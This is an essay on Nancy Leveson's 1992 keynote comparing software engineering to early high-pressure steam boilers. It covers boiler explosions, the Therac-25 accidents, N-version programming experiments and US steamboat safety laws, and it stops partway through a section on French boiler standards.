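# Nancy Leveson's steam boiler analogy and its use in arguments about regulating software and AI

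## The 1992 keynote and its account of exploding boilers

Nancy Leveson, an American researcher in software safety, drew the steam boiler analogy in a 1992 keynote address. It compares software engineering to the early decades of the high-pressure steam engine, in which steam well above atmospheric pressure drives the piston directly. The early engines were powerful and cheap to run, but their boilers killed thousands of people before engineers understood why they burst. Leveson thought software was at a similar stage, because computers were taking control of dangerous machinery faster than anyone was learning why programs fail. Other writers have since used the comparison, lately in disputes over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence.

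### Leveson and her paper

Leveson earned her doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1980, taught computer science at Irvine and the University of Washington, and later became a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. She had not planned to work on safety. She told MIT News that about a week into her first faculty job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called for help with a torpedo that had 15 microprocessors on it. His team had no idea what to do about the software. She said it sounded like a reliability problem, meaning whether the parts do what their specification says. He replied that it was a safety problem. He worked in system safety, a discipline developed by aerospace engineers working on ballistic missiles in the 1950s. Its practitioners look for hazards, which are states of a whole system that can lead to an accident, and try to design them out or control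 them. Leveson uses this distinction between reliability and safety throughout the boiler paper.

The printed address, Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), is on pages 2 to 14 of the proceedings of the 14th International Conference on Software Engineering. A shorter version, Leveson's *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994), ran in the October issue of the magazine *Computer*, on pages 65 to 73. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted the full text. By then Leveson had given another keynote at the same conference series. Castor (2020), in *nancy leveson*, recalls that she opened it with a line she credited to Mark Twain, about the trouble that comes from "what we know for sure that just ain't so".

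Leveson's boiler history is second-hand and comes mostly from two works, which she cites. She takes the account of the American explosions and the political response to them from John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", in *Technology and Culture*. She takes the material on James Watt and his views on what engineers owe the public from Cameron and Millard's 1985 book *Technology Assessment: A Historical Approach*. She also uses Richard Hills's *Power from Steam* (1989) for the technical side. At least one later historian thinks Burke is one-sided, and if he is, so is Leveson. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, a thesis on steamboat safety devices based on Treasury Department letters, complains that recent authors habitually cite Burke and so "reinforce the distortions of his approach".

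### How a boiler bursts

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel, partly full of water, with a fire beneath it and often with hot gas passing through it in tubes called flues. Water boils at 100 °C in the open air, but in a closed vessel the trapped steam raises the pressure, which raises the boiling point. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, water stays liquid up to about 170 °C, as long as the boiler wall holds the pressure in.

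Then some part of the wall gives way, perhaps because corrosion has thinned it, the iron was poor from the start, or a rivet hole has cracked. Overheating was the cause most people on the rivers feared. Water carries heat away from the iron it touches, so when the level drops below the top of a flue, the bare metal can glow red and lose its strength. American riverboats had very little margin for a drop in water level. According to Bernhardt, the water in a steamboat boiler typically stood one inch above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that refilled the boiler, so the pump usually stopped when the boat did. If passengers crowded to one side at a landing, the boat tipped and water drained out of the boilers on the high side.

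When the wall opens, the pressure falls to that of the air outside, and the water is suddenly some 70 degrees hotter than liquid water can be at that pressure. By standard steam tables, about an eighth of the water by weight flashes into steam. Steam at atmospheric pressure takes up well over a thousand times the volume of the water it came from, so the contents expand to about 200 times their former volume almost at once. By the same calculation, less than a fiftieth of the water in a boiler at 5 psi would turn to steam. *Under pressure*, a guide from the insurer FM, describes the event in much the same way today, as the failure of a pressure part followed by a sudden release of expanding steam and water. It distinguishes this from a firebox explosion, in which unburned fuel ignites and which generally does less damage.

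According to Bernhardt, a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi held about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder, and a steamboat boiler held hundreds of gallons. In December 1850, two of the four boilers on the steamboat *Knoxville* exploded at a New Orleans wharf. The blast threw the other two in opposite directions. One passed through the cabin of the boat alongside and came to rest in the ladies' cabin of another, and the *Knoxville*'s iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third.

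### Watt, Trevithick and Evans

Leveson's story properly starts with Watt. In the IEEE PSES text, he is an instrument maker at Glasgow University in 1786, repairing a classroom model of a Newcomen engine, an older type used for pumping mines. The date is wrong, though this does not affect her argument. Historians usually put the repair in the 1760s, and Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia, dates Watt's work on the separate condenser, the improvement that grew out of the repair, to 1763. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) places a Watt engine in a working cotton mill by 1785, a year before Leveson's date for the repair.

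Watt's engine got much of its force from a vacuum. Steam filled the cylinder and then condensed in a separate cold vessel, leaving a near-vacuum on one side of the piston while steam at roughly atmospheric pressure pushed on the other. This made the engine fairly safe but fairly weak, because the push could not much exceed 15 psi without a higher boiler pressure. Leveson puts the pressure in the machines built by Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, at 5 to 15 psi. She does not say whether she is measuring from a vacuum or from atmospheric pressure, so her upper figure could mean either about atmospheric pressure or about twice that. Bernhardt gives 4 to 8 psi for engines of this type on eastern American steamboats.

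Higher steam pressure would have meant more power for less money. Watt opposed it because he thought the danger of explosion was unacceptable, and he and Boulton refused to build high-pressure engines. Their patent expired in 1800. Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in England at about that time, and Oliver Evans patented his in the United States in 1804. Both men eliminated the condenser and used steam pressure to push the piston directly.

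Cameron and Millard, whom Leveson quotes at length, portray Watt as a man who had lost control of his invention. In their account, less skilled engineers would develop high-pressure steam even if he refused to, so he could only warn the public and remind his colleagues of their duties. But Watt was also a manufacturer with competitors. In a letter Leveson reproduces, Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were doing their utmost to spread false reports of an explosion. Leveson does not discuss Watt's possible commercial motive. He was right about the danger whatever his motive, but he may have been a less exemplary engineer than her account suggests.

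The explosion in Trevithick's letter was very probably the one at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. Yodaiken (2005), in *why programs fail and get hacked*, quotes Hills's account of it. The trained attendant, a boy, had left his post to fish for eels, and the labourer who shut the engine down in his absence did not open the safety valve, so the steam could not escape. Yodaiken had posted the passage in 1995 to the Risks Digest, an online forum about computer accidents, and he comments that software is still at the stage of boilers before safety equipment. The comparison does not quite fit the Greenwich boiler, which had a safety valve but no competent person attending it.

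Watt's campaign and a few well-publicised accidents slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England. As late as 1842, a German supporter complained that talk of its risks had "disgusted the industrial community". The engine faced far fewer obstacles on American rivers, where boats had to push against strong currents in very shallow water. Without a condenser, it was light, compact, and easy to repair. Bernhardt reports that pressures there began at 50 to 125 psi and passed 200 by the mid-1850s.

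Boiler technology had not kept up with engine technology. Leveson blames inferior materials, poor workmanship and inadequately trained mechanics, and the thesis supports her. Riverboat boilers were made of iron or copper sheets, typically three-sixteenths to a quarter of an inch thick, riveted together. Some were so thin that an onlooker could see their sides swell and shrink as the engine's valves opened and closed. People often complained that boiler iron carried fraudulent quality stamps. Burke attributes the explosions to builders ignoring Evans's design rules. Bernhardt disputes this, pointing out that Evans himself recommended ways of working the steam that caused sudden and often dangerous surges of pressure.

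### Why safety valves and fusible plugs disappointed

Leveson writes that public pressure pushed the makers into adding two safety features. One was the safety valve, in which a weight or lever holds an opening shut until steam at a set pressure lifts it. The other was the fusible plug, a piece of soft metal in the boiler wall that should melt and let the steam out when the boiler gets too hot. The makers publicised both widely, but the number of explosions kept rising.

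Her first explanation is ignorance. Engineers had quickly learned a good deal about heat, steam in the cylinder and the strength of engine parts, but they knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion affected it. According to the IEEE PSES text, they did not understand the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the nineteenth century. In the 1830s, some people blamed explosions on hydrogen collecting in the boiler, and reported a mysterious blue flame just before the blast. Others suspected electricity. A more respectable theory held that cold water striking red-hot iron made steam faster than any boiler could withstand.

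Alexander Dallas Bache, a Philadelphia physicist, concluded from that last idea that the safety valve, the standard protection against explosions, might cause one. He reasoned that opening the valve relieves the pressure on the water, which then foams up over the overheated metal and turns to more steam than the valve can pass. In 1831 he published a design that propped the valve permanently open and used a plate of fusible metal to hold the steam in until the plate melted. Engineers who followed the scientific journals could have read his argument.

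The valve also opens at a fixed pressure, which the builder chooses on the assumption that the iron is sound. A flue softened by heat, or a plate half rusted through, can fail well below that pressure even when the valve works perfectly. Fusible metal was meant to protect against overheating, and France had required it on factory boilers since 1823, as thin plates of lead and tin over one-inch holes. But a plate worked only once. When it melted, nearly all the steam escaped, which could suddenly leave a boat without an engine in a strong current or near a lee shore. French observers also caught attendants pouring cold water on the plates to stop them from melting.

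That habit is part of Leveson's second explanation. Designers had assumed that owners and operators "would behave rationally, conscientiously, and capably". But the operators had little training and barely understood the engine's limits, and overriding the safety devices to get more work done was profitable. Bernhardt gives plenty of evidence for this, including a report from 1830 of a captain who jumped on his safety valve during a race and swore he would beat the other boat or blow up.

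He also has evidence that complicates it. River engineers needed bursts of extra power to avoid rocks and other boats, and he says that lack of power in a swift current had drowned many more passengers than boiler explosions had killed. Engineers who tied down a safety valve were sometimes greedy or showing off, but sometimes they were choosing the smaller danger. Leveson emphasizes economic incentives and leaves this out. It would have supported her case well, because system safety warns against designing one component without considering the rest, and a device that protects the boiler by stopping the boat is an example of that mistake.

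The later history of fusible metal supports the same conclusion. Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, developed a "safety guard" that used a fusible alloy to warn the engineer of an unsafe boiler, and by 1855 the Treasury Department had put it on hundreds of steamboats. Engineers called it "humbug" and a nuisance, and resisted it until inspectors quietly dropped it in the early 1860s. According to Bernhardt, it apparently did not work well.

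Leveson notes that when a boiler burst, most of the blame fell on owners and operators, and critics rarely blamed the engineer who had designed it. She then traces several decades of legislation and ends with one long sentence about how Americans came to accept enforced standards. It covers associations for preventing explosions, then insurance companies, and finally the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, through whose efforts "uniform boiler codes were adopted". She writes only that clause about the codes, and doesn't say when they were adopted, what they required or how they became law. The remaining two-thirds of the paper is about software, and "we" there always means the people who write software or do research on it. She mentions lawmakers mainly as a threat, warning that if software engineers do not insist on minimum levels of competence and safety themselves, "the government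 will step in and do it for us".

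## Six parallels with software and the evidence behind them

Leveson organizes the software part of her keynote around six statements about steam, following each with what she sees as the same problem in software. Her evidence for these parallels is very uneven, ranging from a controlled experiment with a million test runs to a story about an airline she does not name.

### Software lags behind hardware

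Leveson argues that by 1992 software engineering lagged behind computer hardware, just as boilers had lagged behind the engines they fed. She first advises keeping programs simple and adding complexity slowly. Her example of good practice is the fully computerised shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, for which the utility Ontario Hydro had recently obtained a licence. It had about 6,000 lines of plain code, backed by hardware timers that are triggered if the program stalls. The design was simple enough for analysts to check with formal mathematical methods as well as ordinary tests. At Sizewell B in England, the shutdown system then under review had 100,000 lines of code and 300 to 400 microprocessors. It also controlled the reactor in normal running, which broke the basic rule of reactor design that shutdown equipment should be completely independent of the equipment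 that runs the reactor.

Leveson compares the two plants' designs, not their safety records, and she reports no failure at either. Her sources are also uneven, since she co-wrote one of the two papers she cites on Darlington but takes her description of Sizewell B from a newspaper article. The comparison is a good argument that engineers can check a small program in ways they cannot check a large one, but it can't show that Sizewell B was dangerous.

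Her second piece of advice is to trust computers less and keep the hardware safeguards. She has a much better example for this one, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which she investigated herself. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays takes an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. The beam hits a target to produce the X-rays, and a filter absorbs most of them. A turntable moves the target and filter into place. If the turntable is in the wrong position when the strong beam comes on, the patient gets a massive overdose.

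Machines of this kind normally had interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the checks. In the keynote, Leveson counts seven accidents between 1985 and 1987, citing an unpublished manuscript. The published version, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), lists six known accidents: Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985; Hamilton, Ontario, in July; Yakima, Washington, in December; Tyler, Texas, twice in the spring of 1986; and Yakima again in January 1987. Six is the right number, and Leveson has used it since. The hospital physicist at Marietta estimated that his patient received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

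The Therac-20, an older machine, contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner implicate in the Tyler deaths on the Therac-25. It still had its hardware interlocks, and the error injured nobody. This is close to a natural experiment, and it is the clearest illustration in Leveson's work of the difference between reliability and safety. The danger from the error depended on the machine's hardware, so nobody could have judged the software's safety by examining the code alone.

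AECL's own 1983 risk analysis excluded programming errors, then put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification. The case shows how a manufacturer can talk itself into replacing interlocks with software, though one machine isn't enough evidence to establish how often doing so is a mistake.

### Unknown causes and untested remedies

Engineers did not know why boilers burst, and Leveson thinks software engineers knew little more about why their programs went wrong. She divides the early life of a technology into invention and evaluation, and complains that her field was stuck in invention, producing new languages and tools without finding out whether the earlier ones had worked. She uses the parser, the part of a compiler that works out the grammatical structure of a program, to show what theory can do. In the 1950s and early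 1960s, programmers skilfully built parsers by hand for each new language. Once researchers had a formal theory of grammars, they could write software that generated parsers automatically.

Leveson wants the same for methods that people were already recommending for dangerous systems. Experiments are needed to find out whether formal methods lead programmers to make fewer errors or just different ones, whether the resulting programs are safer, and what the methods cost. Mathematics can't answer these questions, because people have to use the methods. Leveson offers no survey of how much software research tested its claims, so this parallel rests mostly on her judgement as a leading researcher in the field. The parallel is also loose, because boiler engineers didn't understand a physical process, whereas a programmer can in principle read every line of a program. Leveson says the missing knowledge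 in software is how people make mistakes when they write programs.

Her third parallel follows from this. The boilers' safety devices worked less well than expected because their designers did not understand the accidents, and she sees the same flaw in N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical components wear out at random and seldom fail at the same time. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and different teams may make the same mistake.

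How often two programs fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose each program fails once in 1,000 runs. The probability that both fail on the same run is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails when the first has. If the failures are independent, the second chance is still 1 in 1,000, so both fail together once in a million runs. But if some inputs are hard for everybody, the second program might fail on one in ten of the runs where the first fails. Each program would still fail once in 1,000 runs, but they would fail together once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

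Knight and Leveson tested for independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities work separately to write the same program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

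Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 126 times expected from the measured failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

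The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The two researchers concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

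Voting did reduce failures. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single version failed on average 7 times in 10,000 runs, while a group of three failed about 4 times in 100,000, roughly an eighteenfold improvement. But if failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about once in a million runs, so the usual theory overstated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

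The reply was aimed at Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, who promoted N-version programming. They objected that the programs were small, casual classroom work and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The programs were indeed small, at under about 1,000 lines each. But a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, then repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method much closer to the one Avizienis recommended. The team also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

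Knight and Leveson said that their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others. In the keynote, Leveson drops this caveat and writes that multiple software versions do not meet the assumption of different failure modes. Two experiments on small programs can't establish that for all software, but they don't need to, because anyone who relies on independence in an aircraft has the burden of proving it. US regulators interpreted their rule for critical aircraft systems as allowing no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

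The other old objection to the method, its cost, is weakening. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions of a program again now that language models can write them cheaply. The experimenters still have to find out whether the versions share mistakes.

### Organisations, operators and training

Leveson's evidence for the last three parallels is weaker, though the claims are plausible. Steam engineers designed safety devices without considering the people who would use them. Her software example is a major airline known for the best aircraft maintenance in the world. It gave its maintenance staff an expert system, a program meant to reproduce an expert's decisions. The staff began leaving decisions to the computer, and the quality of maintenance fell. The airline changed the program so that it provided only information,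 and only on request, and quality rose again. Leveson gives no name, date, figures or citation, so nobody can check the story. It would otherwise be quite persuasive evidence, because the decline reversed when the suspected cause was removed.

She adds that nearly every major accident of the previous 20 years involved serious organisational and management failures, and lists Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Challenger, Bhopal and Flixborough. All five had safety programmes and devices that management undermined. But she looks only at disasters. To know how much bad management contributes, she would also need to know how common it is in organisations that have had no disaster.

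Her fifth parallel is that operators took the blame for boiler explosions and still take it for accidents with computers. She cites an Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies, in which crews recovered from equipment and maintenance problems 659 times and made only 10 errors. She sets this against the common belief that pilot error causes most aircraft accidents, but the numbers don't contradict that belief, because an emergency from which the crew recovers is not an accident. Subtracting the recoveries leaves 22 cases. Her wording leaves open whether all 10 errors fall among them, but if they do, pilots were at fault in nearly half. The study does show how often people recover from machine failures, which matters to any proposal to remove human operators.

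The Therac-25 is a better example here too. Its error messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After most faults, operators could resume treatment by pressing one key. One operator testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The operator at Hamilton can't reasonably be blamed for pressing the key repeatedly, because the display read "no dose" after each attempt. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

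Finally, Leveson compares the untrained mechanics of the steamboat era with people who wrote safety-critical software in 1992. Her only evidence in the keynote is a man with a nuclear engineering degree who told her he built aircraft control software without really understanding aeronautics. The Therac-25 investigation again provides stronger evidence. One programmer wrote the machine's software over several years, with very little documentation, and AECL employees questioned under oath could not describe his education or experience.

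### Her terms for regulation

Leveson discusses regulation by comparing three inventors. In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned against high-voltage electricity, much as Watt had against high-pressure steam, and argued for a safer low-voltage system. Both men had safer products to sell, and they only delayed the technologies they opposed. Elihu Thomson, another electrical inventor, also thought high voltage was too dangerous, but he designed safety devices for it and argued that companies that led in safety engineering would have a commercial advantage. Leveson thinks Thomson's approach is more practical and more likely to work for computers in dangerous systems.

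Leveson does not say what Thomson's devices were or whether they saved anyone. The example also conflicts somewhat with her boiler history, in which safety valves and fusible plugs are "technological fixes" that failed, because Thomson was looking for a technological fix too. She could answer that a fix works when its designers understand the hazard, but then software engineers could follow Thomson's approach only after doing the research she says they had neglected.

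Leveson's recommendations for software engineers are more definite than those for software. Many US government standards required critical engineering projects to have at least one licensed professional engineer, who accepted responsibility for the quality of the work. Nothing similar applied to the software engineers on the same projects. Leveson wants her profession to set minimum levels of competence and safety for them.

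She is much more cautious about technical standards. A standard that prescribes a particular method tends to fall behind the technology, and manufacturers may feel no duty to do more than it requires. Companies that stand to profit from a technique sometimes dominate the drafting, which can weaken the rules or favour methods "with more commercial than technical value". Standards can also shift responsibility from the manufacturer to a government agency that has far less control over the product.

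A bad standard can also increase risk. Some of the software standards under discussion in 1992 treated safety as another word for reliability, or as the reliability of a protection system. Leveson explains the mistake with the example of fire. A builder can install smoke detectors and sprinklers, which protect the building only if they work, or use materials that don't burn. A standard that defines safety as having reliable sprinklers discourages builders from considering nonflammable materials.

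Leveson gives both sides of the historical evidence on regulation, which is mixed. Critics blamed the slow spread of electricity in Britain on strict rules, including needlessly high insulation requirements. Many British engineers replied that the rules also reduced fires and injuries, and that accidents in the less regulated United States were "so common as to be part and parcel of the system".

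She proposes flexible standards instead of prescribed methods. The standards would set general criteria for an acceptable method, and competent engineers would take personal responsibility for choosing one. This avoids most of the problems she lists, but somebody must judge whether a method meets the criteria, and by her own account nobody had scientifically established that most software engineering methods worked. In the closing lines of the IEEE PSES text, she invokes Edison and writes that more government regulation "may not be to anyone's benefit" but is inevitable unless engineers ensure safety and competence themselves, which is a prediction and a warning to colleagues rather than a request for regulation.

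Leveson's own cases support regulation somewhat more than she does. Darlington, her model of careful software, needed a licence. In the Therac-25 case, Canada's radiation protection bureau wrote to AECL in November 1985 asking for additional hardware interlocks and software changes, more than four months before the first overdose at Tyler. AECL cut the number of times an operator could resume after a fault from five to three, but did not install the independent check on the turntable. The regulator had identified much of the problem but had not yet forced the company to act. Leveson and Turner mostly credit the eventual repairs to the hospitals that used the machine, whose physicists found the faults and pressed the manufacturer. They repeat the keynote's warnings about overly strict standards, but add that someone has to represent the public against a company's desire for profit.

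### Later versions of the argument

Leveson shortened the analogy to one paragraph in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, published in *Safety Science* in 2004. She kept the gap between boilers and engines, the ignorance about explosions and the failed safety devices, but dropped Watt, the operators and the poor training. She also changed the ending. In 1992 she had credited an 1852 American law with reducing steamboat accidents. In 2004 she didn't mention the law, and wrote that accident rates fell rapidly once engineers understood how boilers generate steam and could introduce effective procedures.

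Yet she is more favourable towards government in the same paper. She argues that companies are under pressure to sell quickly and cheaply and that people can no longer control the risks around them, so "government will have to step in" to provide the protection people demand. She thinks the alternative, the courts, could stifle innovation more. In the keynote she said regulation would follow if engineers failed in their duty, but now she expects it because of commercial pressure, however conscientious the engineers are.

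Her theory of accidents had also changed. Most accident models describe a chain of events, usually starting with a broken component or a human error. Leveson argues that these models miss accidents in which every component works as specified but the combination is dangerous. She gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft as an example. She is also more critical of redundancy than she had been in the N-version debate. In flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy, and none came from the simpler control software.

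Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looks back after 30 years without mentioning steam, but repeats many of the keynote's complaints. She says engineers still replace hardware safeguards with software, confuse reliability with safety and blame operators for bad design. She now takes a harder line on standards, arguing that they should never name specific techniques, because such standards go out of date almost immediately and may take a decade to update. But she also calls current US regulation of medical software weak, and her best example of success is a strict government programme, the submarine safety programme that the US Navy set up after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. It accepts only verifiable evidence, which excludes probabilities about the future. Before the programme, the Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average, and Leveson reports that it has lost none in the programme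 since. Other things about submarines changed too, but that record is far better than anything she could offer in 1992.

Her view of what goes wrong with software has changed most. She now says that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program met its specification but the specification was unsafe. The Therac-25 is an exception because it had coding errors, and Leveson and Turner had already called it unusual for that reason. *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (Leveson, 2020) repeats the claim about requirements and adds, in lines quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". In 1992 she had wanted experiments to find out whether formal methods made systems safer, but by 2020 she thought these methods could not address flawed requirements, which she considered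 the main problem.

Leveson may be overstating how often poor requirements cause software accidents. Johnson, of the University of Glasgow, and Holloway, of NASA, agree that many software failures begin with poor requirements. But they warn that investigators often find it hard to separate these from mistakes made later in development, and that it is misleading to assume poor requirements lie behind every such accident. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always say that the specification should have ruled out what happened.

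In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), Leveson and Thomas apply the same reasoning to official approval. Certifiers still rely largely on methods from the era of electromechanical equipment, which involve estimating how likely each component is to fail and adding redundancy where the risk looks too high. Leveson and Thomas want new certification methods that cover software, operators and management together. They also want engineers to design safety in from the start, because inspecting a finished system cannot make it safe.

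## What the record of boiler regulation shows

Leveson's boiler history follows Burke's, in which steamboats kept exploding until enlightened federal laws stopped the explosions. The laws and the figures economic historians have compiled since Burke support only part of this account. Evidence from Europe complicates it further, because France and Britain took opposite approaches to factory boilers but had similar explosion rates.

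### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments. Historians consider this payment the first federal grant for scientific research, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft paper by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994). From 1831 to 1836 Bache led a team that tested boilers and boiler materials, and blew up some of the boilers in a quarry outside the city.

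The team showed that water does not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler, which disproved the hydrogen theory. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they injected more. Many people had believed that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

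The Institute criticised the usual way of checking the water level, which was to open small taps at different heights and see whether water or steam came out. According to IEEE PSES, it also published guidelines for building safer boilers and advised Congress to pass a law that included standards of experience, knowledge and character for engineers.

Apart from a version in its journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in his own report, which had a print run of 10,000. Leveson blames the explosions partly on missing science, and much was missing, but researchers had refuted some of the worst errors by 1836. Their results took more than a decade to reach many of the people who ran boilers.

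### The steamboat acts

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. In July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation. Owners had to obtain a boiler certificate every six months. A federal judge appointed inspectors, but only when an owner or captain applied. The owner paid each inspector five dollars. The inspector had to say whether he thought the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act set no test. Owners also had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", which the act did not define.

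Congress relied mainly on punishment. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a lawsuit the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. One clause may even have been dangerous, because it ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. That was when the iron was most likely to overheat and when Bache's warning about opening the valve applied.

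Complaints about the act began almost at once. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce in 1840, opponents of regulation replied that owners would avoid accidents out of self-interest and that crews had their own lives at stake.

The U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law for passenger steamers in August 1852. Inspectors now drew government salaries and had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits in this test instead of exploding. High-pressure boilers had to withstand one and a half times their working pressure. The act's standard was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good wrought iron a quarter of an inch thick, with a working pressure of at most 110 psi. Makers had to stamp their plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Engineers needed a yearly licence, which inspectors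 could revoke. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve could go to prison for up to 18 months. The act exempted ferries, tugs and towboats.

Langlois and colleagues tested the two acts by comparing explosions with traffic on the western rivers, measured as the total miles travelled by passengers and crew. Their data imply 103 explosions and 1,191 deaths from 1845 to 1852. From 1853 to 1860 there were 47 explosions and 578 deaths, although traffic was more than 70 per cent higher. Explosions per mile travelled fell by about three-quarters. The economists found no such effect for the 1838 act.

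But steamboats had been getting safer for decades. The explosion rate in the five years before the new rules took effect was nearly four-fifths lower than in the late 1820s. Boilermakers had replaced cast iron with wrought iron at the ends of boilers, and better glass had made it practical to watch the water level through a tube. The most important improvement was perhaps the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was at a dock. The paper also credits more concentrated ownership, on the theory that an owner with a larger share had more reason to train and supervise the crew. But ownership can't explain the early progress, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to 32 per cent during the 1830s and fell only later.

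The paper's projection implies that about 130 explosions would have occurred from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the actual 47. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so the law probably brought forward some improvement that would have come anyway. The law's effect is also hard to separate from that of the new pumps. They were spreading just before 1852, and the act then required an ample water supply whether or not the boat was moving.

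Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, and they call 1849, the year of the Patent Office report, arguably a watershed. Their own tests give this little support. They found no sudden improvement starting around 1848 or 1850, but they did find clear improvement after 1852. Research may have helped gradually, but their data can't separate its effect from the effect of thousands of small improvements by mechanics.

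Leveson writes that the 1852 act "corrected the problems with steamboat boilers". The act greatly reduced those problems but did not end them. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana*, crowded with Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons, exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis, killing more people than any earlier boiler explosion. Estimates of the dead range from just under 1,200 to about 1,800. Even the lowest is about twice the number killed by all the boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. The act prohibited carrying more passengers than the inspectors' certificate allowed, but the *Sultana* had more than 2,000 people on board and a legal capacity of 376.

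Congress tightened the rules the following year in its *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers*, which does not mention the *Sultana*. The act capped working pressure at 150 psi, required an extra safety valve that the crew could not reach, and brought freight boats under inspection. In 1871, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* extended the annual boiler tests to steamers generally and removed local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications. The inspection service also gained a central office. Under the codified law, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a supervising inspector-general and the regional supervisors met as a board in Washington every January. The economists' figures stop in 1860, so they can't show what these later acts achieved.

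### How many people the steamboats killed

Leveson's figures for steamboats come from the Commissioner of Patents, who estimated that 233 explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, an average of about 11 per explosion. The historian Louis Hunter later put the deaths for the same period at 3,270. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 explosions on western waters over three decades and 45 in the rest of the country.

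These totals can make the risk to each traveller look larger than it was. Around 1850, boiler explosions on the western rivers killed about one person for every 10 million miles travelled. American drivers had a similar death rate in the mid-1940s, although the road figures count vehicle miles, and the river figures leave out fires and boats that sank after hitting snags. Hunter thought legislators responded less to the total than to the shock of individual disasters close to home.

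### French formulas and British insurers

The federal steamboat acts did not cover the boilers in factories and mills. For these, the best evidence on regulation comes from Europe. According to Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, France imposed rules in 1823, when it had only about 200 steam engines and none had yet caused an accident there. In 1828 the government fixed the minimum thickness of a boiler wall with a formula:

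t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

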